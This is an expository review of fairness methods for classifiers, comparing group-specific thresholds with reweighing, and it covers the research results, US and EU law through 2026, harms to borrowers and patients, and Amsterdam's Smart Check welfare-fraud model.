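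All the data were tables, and the fairness criterion was always equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt suggest that gradient boosting avoided the failures Woodworth and colleagues described because it produces nearly ideal scores on such data. They warn that this may be less true of smaller datasets. Their additional results on the medical survey, which has far fewer records than any of the census tasks, were the least certain. Xian and Zhao cite a 2023 proof by Globus-Harris and colleagues that gives a more exact condition. Post-processing can match in-processing if the original scores are multicalibrated, meaning calibrated within many overlapping subsets of people as well as overall. The model that dropped a useful feature does not meet this condition, because people with the same score but different values of the feature have very different chances of repaying.

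### When the group is unknown

Cruz and Hardt's rule also needs each person's group at decision time, information that many lenders and employers do not have. A method that uses groups only during training is more restricted, so a fair comparison requires a threshold rule that also doesn't use the group at decision time.

Attribute-blind post-processing replaces a person's known group with estimated probabilities of belonging to each group. For demographic parity, the person's threshold is then an average of the group thresholds, weighted by those probabilities, as in the rules Menon and Williamson derived for binary decisions. Xian and Zhao extended the idea to decisions with more than two outcomes and to several parity criteria in one framework.

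Their method first trains ordinary models to predict the outcome and the group. A linear program then calculates a penalty or bonus for each combination of group and decision, and the rule chooses the decision with the lowest sum of expected error and expected penalty. Equal opportunity and equalized odds apply to people with a particular outcome, such as members of group B who would repay. Nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made, so these criteria also require an estimate of the probability of each combination of group and outcome, even if the group is known.

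Xian and Zhao proved that the multicalibration error of these estimates limits the remaining unfairness. The estimated group shares have to be right among people the rule treats alike, but each person's group does not have to be predicted correctly. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and the people the rule accepts include 500 who are estimated to be 80% group A. If only 60% of them are in group A, the estimate is 100 acceptances too high for group A and 100 too low for group B. The estimated selection rates could then be equal while the true rates differ by 20 percentage points.

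Inaccurate outcome scores lower accuracy without necessarily widening the gap. Xian and Zhao's bounds suggest that the loss of accuracy is more sensitive to these errors when the tolerance is small. Xian and Zhao give this as one reason why accuracy tends to drop quickly as a rule approaches exact parity.

A person's recorded group can also be wrong. Suppose one in ten people in each group of the example population is randomly recorded in the other group. A lender could accept 57% of each recorded group by using separate thresholds, with a lottery for some people who score 0.4. It would then accept about 62% of the people who truly belong to group A and 52% of those who truly belong to group B.

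*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) addresses a version of this problem in which noise is added to group labels to protect privacy. Applying Hardt, Price and Srebro's procedure to the noisy labels does not guarantee equalized odds for the true groups. The paper proposes starting with a model that does not use the noisy label, which makes it possible to estimate the model's error rates for the true groups. A modified linear program then uses those estimates to set the final rule.

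### Comparisons that include reweighing

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compared reweighing with equalized-odds thresholds on four census tasks. The main results use logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Thresholds at first appeared to do much worse than reweighing, lowering accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. When they narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary model's in only 1.7% of cases.

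Tomar also counted how often a narrower gap by race or sex came with a worse result for a subgroup defined by both, such as Black women. This happened in 94.2% of cases for thresholds and in roughly a third for reweighing and for a method that blends records from different states and years. But the count included any case in which accuracy for the worst-served subgroup fell by half a point, which is hard to avoid when overall accuracy falls by 13 points. Among the few threshold cases whose accuracy stayed within one point of the ordinary model's, the rate was 61.7%. Rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed gave 55%, a difference within the margin of error.

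The large loss of accuracy arose partly because Tomar fitted the thresholds, but not the reweighed classifier, to maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. This measure counts rare and common outcomes equally, so a rule that maximises it can predict the rare outcome far more often than is best for ordinary accuracy. The loss in balanced accuracy was still substantial, at 5.7 points, but the comparison does not show that reweighing is better than thresholds fitted for the same goal.

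Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used the same goal. On data from the lender Lending Club, adjusting thresholds made the predicted default rate almost equal across income groups, at about 40% in each. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted, and the original model had predicted default for less than 4%.

Narla did not test reweighing, but the eight evaluations show that other details of the set-up can reverse a result. In 14 combinations of model and dataset, selection rates differed between groups by more than 20 percentage points, and adjusting thresholds narrowed the gap in only nine of them. Four of the five failures disappeared when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose result could determine the largest gap between any two groups.

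The fifth failure came from fitting the thresholds to the same records as the model. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had memorised its training records on student performance, so its scores on them were a poor guide to its scores on new students. Thresholds fitted to those records widened the gap from 23.5 to 36.3 percentage points. When Narla fitted them to records not used to train the model, the gap fell to 0.7 points. Thresholds also widened the gap in three of the four combinations where it was originally below five points, so a designer should check whether the gap is worth correcting.

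An implementation can also misidentify which group is disadvantaged. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six post-processing methods on 168,550 student records from a Canadian college. Two of the implementations judged disadvantage by group size, so they favoured groups that were already ahead.

Larger comparisons give less direct evidence. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares eight methods, including reweighing and equalized-odds post-processing, on 44 tasks. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, depending on the method. The choice of method therefore matters, but a larger rise does not make a method better unless accuracy and the remaining gap are also comparable.

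Weighting may also work better than results from Kamiran and Calders's formula suggest. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* compares weights calculated from the data with weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates. Across eleven datasets, the algorithm could find better balances between accuracy and parity, although the benefit depended heavily on the parity criterion. A strong test of weighting against threshold adjustment would therefore also tune the weights, measure the remaining parity gap, and choose thresholds that allow the same gap.

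### Changing the balance after training

Even where reweighing performs as well as threshold adjustment, changing the weights means retraining the model. With threshold adjustment, an institution can tighten or relax its parity requirement at any time without retraining. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) tried to keep this advantage while training the model to suit later threshold changes.

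They started from a formula for the accuracy regained when the requirement is relaxed. Each person whose decision changes back adds |2s − 1| expected correct decisions, where s is their score. In the example population, requiring equal selection rates of 30% excludes the 300 people in group A who score 0.6. Selecting them again adds 300 × 0.2 = 60 expected correct decisions among 2,000 people, which raises accuracy from 67% to 70%.

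A small relaxation therefore regains the most accuracy if many people score just on the wrong side of the strictest threshold and that threshold is far from 0.5. Sakata and Fukuchi train the model to transform people's features so that more of the affected scores lie close to the strictest threshold, while still predicting the outcome well. They then set group-specific thresholds as usual.

The method was tested for demographic parity between two groups on two datasets of face photographs and two of tabular records. The next table gives each method's hypervolume, which is the area of the accuracy-disparity graph where points are worse on both measures than at least one of the method's results. A higher value is better. The last column shows the better of two in-processing methods that train a new model for each setting.

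| Dataset | Thresholds on an ordinary model | Sakata and Fukuchi's method | Best method that needs retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photographs) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace (photographs) | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult (table) | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS (table) | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

Sakata and Fukuchi's new method scored higher than ordinary thresholds on all four datasets. On the two tabular datasets, the improvement was smaller than the typical variation between training runs of the ordinary method, but on the photographs it was larger. This fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that thresholds on a good ordinary model are hard to beat on tabular data, and it suggests that changing how the model is trained helps more when the inputs are images. The new method takes somewhat longer to train than an ordinary model, and Sakata and Fukuchi have not yet extended it to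 equalized odds or to more than two groups.

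## What anti-discrimination law allows, 1991 to 2026

Cruz and Hardt found that group-specific thresholds do better on accuracy, but a US employer who uses them to select job applicants risks breaking federal law. Since 1991, employers have been forbidden to use different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests. Reweighing may fall outside the ban because it uses group membership only during training. If the finished classifier doesn't take group membership as an input, it treats applicants with the same features alike. Computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether this difference between the two methods should matter.

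### The aptitude test and the 1991 ban

The US Employment Service used the General Aptitude Test Battery to decide which job-seekers to refer to employers. During the 1980s, many of its offices converted each applicant's raw score into a percentile that compared the applicant only with others in the same group: Black applicants, Hispanic applicants or everyone else.

Applying one cut-off to these percentiles has the same effect as applying group-specific thresholds to the raw scores. In the example population, referring the top 30% of each group achieves demographic parity and requires a threshold of 0.8 in group A and 0.6 in group B.

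Opponents challenged the practice in 1986. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that some critics saw it as intentional racial discrimination. These critics included William Bradford Reynolds, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division. In 1988, the committee called the conversion an effective way to balance productivity and racial equity, but it declined to endorse the system as it stood, partly because of doubts about its legality.

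A year later, the committee concluded that the adjustment was scientifically justified. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so it turned away many people who would have done well, and these errors affected minority workers more. Hardt, Price and Srebro's equal opportunity criterion measures the same disparity in errors.

Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole decided to suspend the whole test. An opinion piece, Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991), objected that this threw out a valid test along with the score conversion. It quoted the lawyer Clint Bolick, who argued that converting scores hid the reasons Black applicants scored lower.

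Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using "different cutoff scores" or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban had support from both parties and almost no opposition in Congress. The section makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy. Corbett-Davies and Goel's proposal to use sex when estimating risk would therefore be hard to defend in a hiring test.

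The statute does not define "employment-related test", so lawyers can dispute whether the term covers a classifier that ranks CVs. *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, a Portland State University course outline, describes the section as open to interpretation, and treats it as a ban on adjustments made after the fact solely to remove a gap. Under that interpretation, group-specific thresholds are illegal, but weights applied before anyone takes the test may be legal. The section does not cover lending, university admissions or bail, where other laws apply.

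### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages one group without adequate justification, even if no one intends the harm.

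The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a case about a company that required workers to have a high school diploma and pass tests. According to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the worker in a disparate impact case first shows, usually with statistics, that a practice has a substantial adverse effect on a protected group. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If it succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

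Federal guidelines from 1978 treat an adverse effect as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. The 0.8 benchmark for the ratio of selection rates also comes from these guidelines. The ratio in the example population is well below 0.8, so an employer with those results would probably have to justify its classifier.

In 1991, Congress banned separate cut-offs for different groups and, in the same act, wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination. An employer can therefore be liable for a gap in selection rates between groups but forbidden to use separate cut-offs, the most direct way to close it.

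Group-specific thresholds can give two applicants with the same score different decisions because they belong to different groups, which fits the ordinary definition of disparate treatment. A classifier trained on reweighed data without the group column always gives the same decision to applicants with the same features. Kamiran and Calders refused to use the group at decision time, partly to avoid claims of reverse discrimination.

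*Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, supports this distinction up to a point. New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But it also accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. Reweighing is closer to designing a test, while moving a group's threshold is closer to changing the results afterward.

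### Parity through proxies

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, challenged the idea that attribute-blind rules avoid unequal treatment. They studied what they called disparate learning processes, methods that use the group in training but hide it from the finished classifier. Reweighing fits this description when the group column is left out of the classifier's inputs.

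If the other features predict a person's group exactly, a classifier that isn't given the group can infer it and make the same decisions as one that is. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a classifier deserves as much legal suspicion as a rule that uses the group openly. If the features predict the group only partly, the classifier favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group, whether or not they belong to it.

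In one simulation of 2,000 job candidates, past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also recorded hair length, which had played no part in hiring but was greater on average among women. A method that penalised the link between sex and predictions raised women's hiring rate to 105% of men's by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the ordinary classifier would have hired, and some long-haired men with less experience gained jobs.

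Few employers would use hair length in a classifier, so Lipton and colleagues also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted women and men at nearly equal rates. The researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex poorly. A model using them ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time.

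The blind method still used them. It changed 43 test applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. It raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's, its maximum. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

The next table shows the same comparison on five public datasets. Each figure is the disadvantaged group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's.

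| Prediction and protected characteristic | Ordinary classifier | Blind method | Thresholds as accurate as the blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 31% | 29% | 52.9% |
| Response to bank marketing, marital status | 82% | 102% | 100.3% |
| Credit default, sex | 88% | 85% | 100.0% |
| Employee departure, marital status | 65% | 69% | 100.4% |
| Customer departure, marital status | 49% | 84% | 100.2% |

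Some of these differences come from the particular blind method, which relies on an approximation. On the credit data, it reduced accuracy from 82% to 74% and also widened the gap. However, Lipton and colleagues proved that no blind rule can be more accurate than the best separate thresholds with the same selection rates.

They did not test reweighing, but the example population shows that it can have the same side effect. Where 80% of the people with the same features are in group A, an ideal reweighed classifier without the group column applies a threshold of about 0.54 to all of them, including the members of group B. Those members needed only 0.5 before reweighing, so a correction meant to help their group makes them worse off. A designer who sets thresholds directly can prevent this by never raising the threshold for the disadvantaged group.

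Lipton and colleagues also warned that blind methods give designers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) extends the point to incentives in society and argues that such a rule may worsen the injustice it is meant to correct.

### The legal replies

Lawyers have argued that technically unequal treatment need not be disparate treatment under the law. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge this debate and cite the law professor Pauline Kim, who argued in 2017 that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from auditing an algorithm and changing it for future applicants. The firefighters had already prepared for the exam under announced rules and taken it, whereas nobody has yet relied on a model still under development. This argument is stronger for reweighing than for separate thresholds, which continue to sort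 future applicants by group.

Courts can treat a rule that does not use race or sex as disparate treatment if someone chose it in order to discriminate, as American officials once did when they used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. If an employer trained a classifier to favour traits common among women, a rejected man could argue that the employer also meant to discriminate.

The employer could answer that the law permits neutral rules adopted to widen opportunity. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in 2023, when it upheld a Virginia high school's admissions policy that sought a more diverse intake without considering any applicant's race. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The comparison with reweighing is imperfect because the school did not calculate its criteria from the race of past applicants. The law clearly bans separate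 cut-offs in employment tests, but whether it permits reweighing still depends on arguments like these.

### US policy since April 2025

President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, as Orrick's *Executive order targets disparate-impact liability, promotes meritocracy* (2025) explains. It also directed the attorney general to start repealing or amending related rules for organisations that receive federal money. The order covers more than employment. The National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability* notes that it directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

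Disparate impact remains part of Title VII because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can still bring their own cases even if federal agencies do not.

In June 2026, the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The office reasoned that the guidelines impose liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and push employers towards decisions based on race. It would presume that aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap between groups and identify an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well.

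The last condition matters here because reweighing usually lowers measured accuracy a little. If a worker offered a reweighed model as the less discriminatory alternative, the employer could answer that it is not equally effective. The opinion does not bind the courts. The EEOC has also sent a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

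Disparate-impact liability is less secure in credit because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination without mentioning effects. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* notes that credit law has nonetheless come to recognize disparate-impact claims. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the act, began work in November 2025 on removing disparate impact from them. By mid-August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped bringing disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission stopped because it believes such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

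Outside mortgage lending, federal rules have long barred most lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. These lenders may therefore have to estimate group membership before they can calculate weights or thresholds.

These changes weaken the federal pressure to close a gap but keep the ban on disparate treatment. Some states have increased the pressure. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The ZIP-code rule could prohibit a blind classifier that narrows a gap by favouring certain neighbourhoods. In California, employment regulations in force since October 2025 make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant when someone challenges an automated decision. Neither state's rules authorise separate cut-offs, which the 1991 act would still forbid in employment tests.

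### The European Union

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. It also permits positive action, or measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has set limits on it.

In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically gave women preference over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give preference to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex.

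No comparable body of rulings deals with classifier thresholds, so these cases can be applied only by analogy. A lower threshold for women automatically accepts some women ahead of men with higher scores, much like the preferences the Court rejected. The reject option changes only uncertain decisions, but it is just as automatic. A preference between nearly equal candidates, with a person free to override it, would be easier to defend.

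Data protection law raises a separate problem because both methods require data on who belongs to which group. EU law restricts the use of special categories of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Correcting a gap between ethnic groups therefore requires special permission, which is not normally needed for a gap between women and men because sex, like age, is not on the list.

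The AI Act of 2024 gave that permission only to providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it. The Commission's draft required only that the processing be necessary, but the Council and Parliament changed this to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

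The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It deleted the original permission in Article 10(5) and inserted a broader one as Article 4a. Companies and public bodies that use high-risk systems may now process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and so may the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet all of these conditions:

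- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
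- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Extending the permission to other systems and users does not require anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have to do so, but the same regulation postponed that duty to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, well after the permission begins to apply.

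Article 4a's conditions suit reweighing better than threshold adjustment, though the article mentions neither. A public body that reweighs its training data, as Amsterdam did for a welfare-fraud model, can delete the sensitive data once the model is finished. Thresholds by ethnicity require each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the conditions on deletion and strict necessity. An organisation that meets every condition may process the data, but discrimination law still determines whether it may treat two people with the same score differently.

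Further changes to data protection law are under negotiation. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed their position on a separate package that would make it easier to use personal data for AI training.

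## Who gains and who loses in practice, 2018 to 2026

A lawful fairness correction can still leave the people it was meant to help worse off. A loan helps a borrower who repays it but harms one who defaults. A designer can also make two groups' rates equal by treating one group worse. Since 2018, researchers have studied how corrections affect each group, first in models and simulations and later with records from a city welfare office and a college.

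### When a lower threshold harms borrowers

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what a loan does to the borrower's credit score. Repaying raises the score and defaulting lowers it. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

gain × p − penalty × (1 − p).

The change in a group's average credit score is the sum of the score changes of everyone in the group who gets a loan, divided by the size of the group. If a lender starts with the safest applicants and accepts more and more of the group, the average rises at first and then falls, as the new borrowers become more likely to default. Liu and colleagues say that a rule causes active harm if it lowers the group's average score, and relative harm if it leaves the average lower than the most profitable rule would.

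Suppose a repaid loan adds 50 points and a default subtracts 60. Groups A and B have the same spread of repayment probabilities as in the example population, but group B is now only a fifth of applicants. The table shows how demographic parity affects group B when two lenders each satisfy it in the most profitable way.

| Lender breaks even at a repayment chance of | Selection rates without parity, A and B | Change in B's average credit score | Selection rates with parity, A and B | Change in B's average credit score |
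|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60%, 30% | +4.0 | 60%, 60% | −0.8 |
| 75% | 30%, 10% | +2.8 | 30%, 30% | +4.0 |

The first lender already accepts everyone in group B who can expect to gain from a loan. Parity makes it lend to people with a 40% chance of repaying, and their defaults outweigh the gains of the other borrowers. The stricter lender had been refusing people with a 60% chance of repaying, who benefit from a loan on average, so parity at that lender helps the group. Equal opportunity would make the first lender accept 58% of group B, which would lower the group's average by 0.4 points.

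Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity causes active harm to the disadvantaged group if that group is small enough and lending to it at the other group's usual rate would lower its average score. The group's size matters because a lender loses less by making too many loans to a small group than by cutting back on loans to a large one. If groups A and B were equal in size, the first lender would instead turn away the people in group A who score 0.6, and nothing would change for group B.

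Without a parity constraint, the most profitable rule never lowers a group's average score if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. This condition is plausible because a lender loses the loan amount when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when the borrower repays.

Liu and colleagues found settings where demographic parity harms borrowers and equal opportunity helps them, and others where the reverse is true. Equal opportunity can even make a lender accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it otherwise would, which happens when scores within that group are very unequal. If a few members have very high scores and the rest have very low ones, the lender may already accept nearly all of those who would repay, and equal opportunity then lowers that share.

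Parity is more likely to help if the lender underestimates the group's ability to repay, because the lender then accepts too few of its members. Liu and colleagues also proposed a more direct approach, choosing the threshold that raises the group's average score the most while limiting the lender's loss of profit. This requires a reliable estimate of how loans affect borrowers, and a lender may not have one.

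The model covers a single round of lending, assumes that a refusal leaves a person's credit score unchanged on average, and leaves out a loan's other effects on the borrower. *FairSense* (2025) considers repeated rounds, in which a system that satisfies demographic parity at launch can become unfair as defaults lower one group's scores. How quickly this happens depends partly on the approval threshold the lender sets and partly on the credit-score penalty for a default, which the lender does not control. *Performative Prediction* (2023) treats delayed impact as one case of a wider problem, in which using a model changes the population it makes predictions about, an effect that a test on past records cannot measure.

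### Levelling down

When the groups were equal in size, the first lender reached parity by refusing loans to group A and offering no more to group B. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. They object to it when the better-off group's loss doesn't benefit the other group.

In one example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can first lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when the extra false alarms become unacceptable, the hospital could still close it by raising the threshold for white patients. This would equalize the true positive rates by missing more cancers in white patients, without helping any Black patients.

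Parity criteria allow this because they require two rates to be equal without specifying how high they should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the criterion. That model tends to raise one group's rate and lower the other's, because both groups contain uncertain decisions, and reversing these reduces accuracy only slightly.

Mittelstadt and colleagues demonstrated levelling down with sample code from two popular fairness libraries. They ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which applies the reductions approach to the Adult data, but allowed its decision tree to grow deeper. Under each of three parity criteria, one group's rate rose and the other's fell. When they ran AIF360's reweighing example on the German Credit data, women's results improved and men's got worse. Two examples cannot establish how common levelling down is. It is easy to miss because developers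 usually report only the gap between the groups, not each group's rate.

One proposed alternative is minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a chosen rate but allow the rates to differ. In the original example population, with a threshold of 0.5, a minimum true positive rate of 75% leaves group A's decisions unchanged and adds 250 acceptances in group B. Accuracy falls to 67.5%, the same as under the most accurate form of equal opportunity, which adds no acceptances. The groups' true positive rates still differ by 2.8 percentage points under the minimum rate.

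Someone still has to choose the minimum, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which further gains stop being worth the errors. A minimum also cannot prevent losses when the number of places is fixed, because each additional acceptance in one group requires a rejection elsewhere. And a minimum helps people only if a positive decision is good for them. The 250 additional borrowers in group B each have a 40% chance of repaying. With the gains and penalties in the lending example above, their defaults would cancel the four-point rise in the group's average credit score. Minimum rates are easier to defend in medical screening, where missing a cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

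### Which group pays for reweighing

Ionescu and colleagues measured levelling down in reweighing by simulating data with accurate labels. In their most important scenario, a fifth of the people belong to a minority in which 13.5% have some condition, compared with 10% of the majority. A positive prediction identifies a person as having the condition, so that they can receive care. In each of 3,000 runs, the researchers simulated 10,000 people, trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of them, with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, and tested the classifiers on the rest.

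With logistic regression, reweighing raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, which means about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. Before reweighing, the share missed was 10.3 percentage points lower in the minority than in the majority. Reweighing narrowed this gap to 2.1 points. About three quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's cases, and the rest came from a drop of about two points in the share of the majority's cases that it missed.

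The next table shows how the cost changes with the size of the group that has the higher base rate.

| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its missed-case rate | Additional missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrower gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

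Small groups lose more because the weights pull every group's scores towards the overall base rate, which is closest to the largest group's. In the first row, reweighing multiplies each minority member's odds by about 0.77, so someone who would have scored 0.5 scores 0.44. In the last row, the same person would score 0.48.

After reweighing, the minority's missed-case rate rose in all six classifiers, by 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The decision tree had started with almost no gap in missed cases, and reweighing created one of 4.3 points. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every classifier, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy and the gap between groups would conclude that reweighing had improved fairness while barely affecting accuracy.

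Biased labels can reverse this assessment. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors are less likely to look for in women from ethnic minorities. If the records miss many of these women's cases, the minority appears to have a lower base rate than it really does, and reweighing raises its scores. In a scenario where the minority had the lower base rate, reweighing cut its missed-case rate by 11.2 points and raised the majority's by 2.0. If missed diagnoses caused the minority's low base rate, that change would correct an error. Lowering a group's scores could also be a correction if officials had investigated that group more aggressively and recorded too many positive cases.

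Even then, the weights would match the size of the bias only by luck. Suppose that 13.5% of the minority truly have the condition but doctors diagnose only half of them. Reweighing would raise the minority's base rate in the training data from 6.75% to the overall recorded rate of about 9.4%, still well below the true 13.5%.

The simulations isolate the effect of the weights by leaving out much that occurs in real data. The features were unrelated to group membership, and the classifiers received each person's group as an input. A classifier that infers the group from proxies may behave differently. Ionescu and colleagues suggest using separate thresholds to equalize missed-case rates directly, but they did not test this. Choosing the most accurate pair of thresholds could also level down.

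### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a reweighed model on real welfare applications in 2023. Caseworkers screen each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to take over the first screening, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants.

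Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including a person's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model let staff see which features led to a score. It flagged every application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an employee then checked whether the case deserved an investigation. A flag counts as a positive decision here, even though applicants don't want one, so a false positive is a person wrongly flagged.

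Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose to equalize what it called the false positive share across groups, because it thought every group should carry the same burden of needless investigations. This share is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares it with other measures for the first version of the model.

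| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. On the false positive rate, in the third row, the ratio is 1.7. The ratios differ because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. The figures imply that about 60% of them had something to investigate, compared with 47% of Dutch applicants. In the last row, the disparity is reversed, with flags on Dutch applicants wrong more often.

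The city tested this version in 2022 on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few institutions do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

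To correct the model, the city reweighed the training data by nationality. Among people whose cases deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among everyone else, it did the reverse. Kamiran and Calders's formula produces the same pattern when the non-Western group has the higher recorded base rate. In testing, the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal.

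The city had corrected only for nationality, and the bias against men persisted. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that reweighing by migration background could still leave migrant women worse off. The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had already called for an end to the project in March 2022. It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

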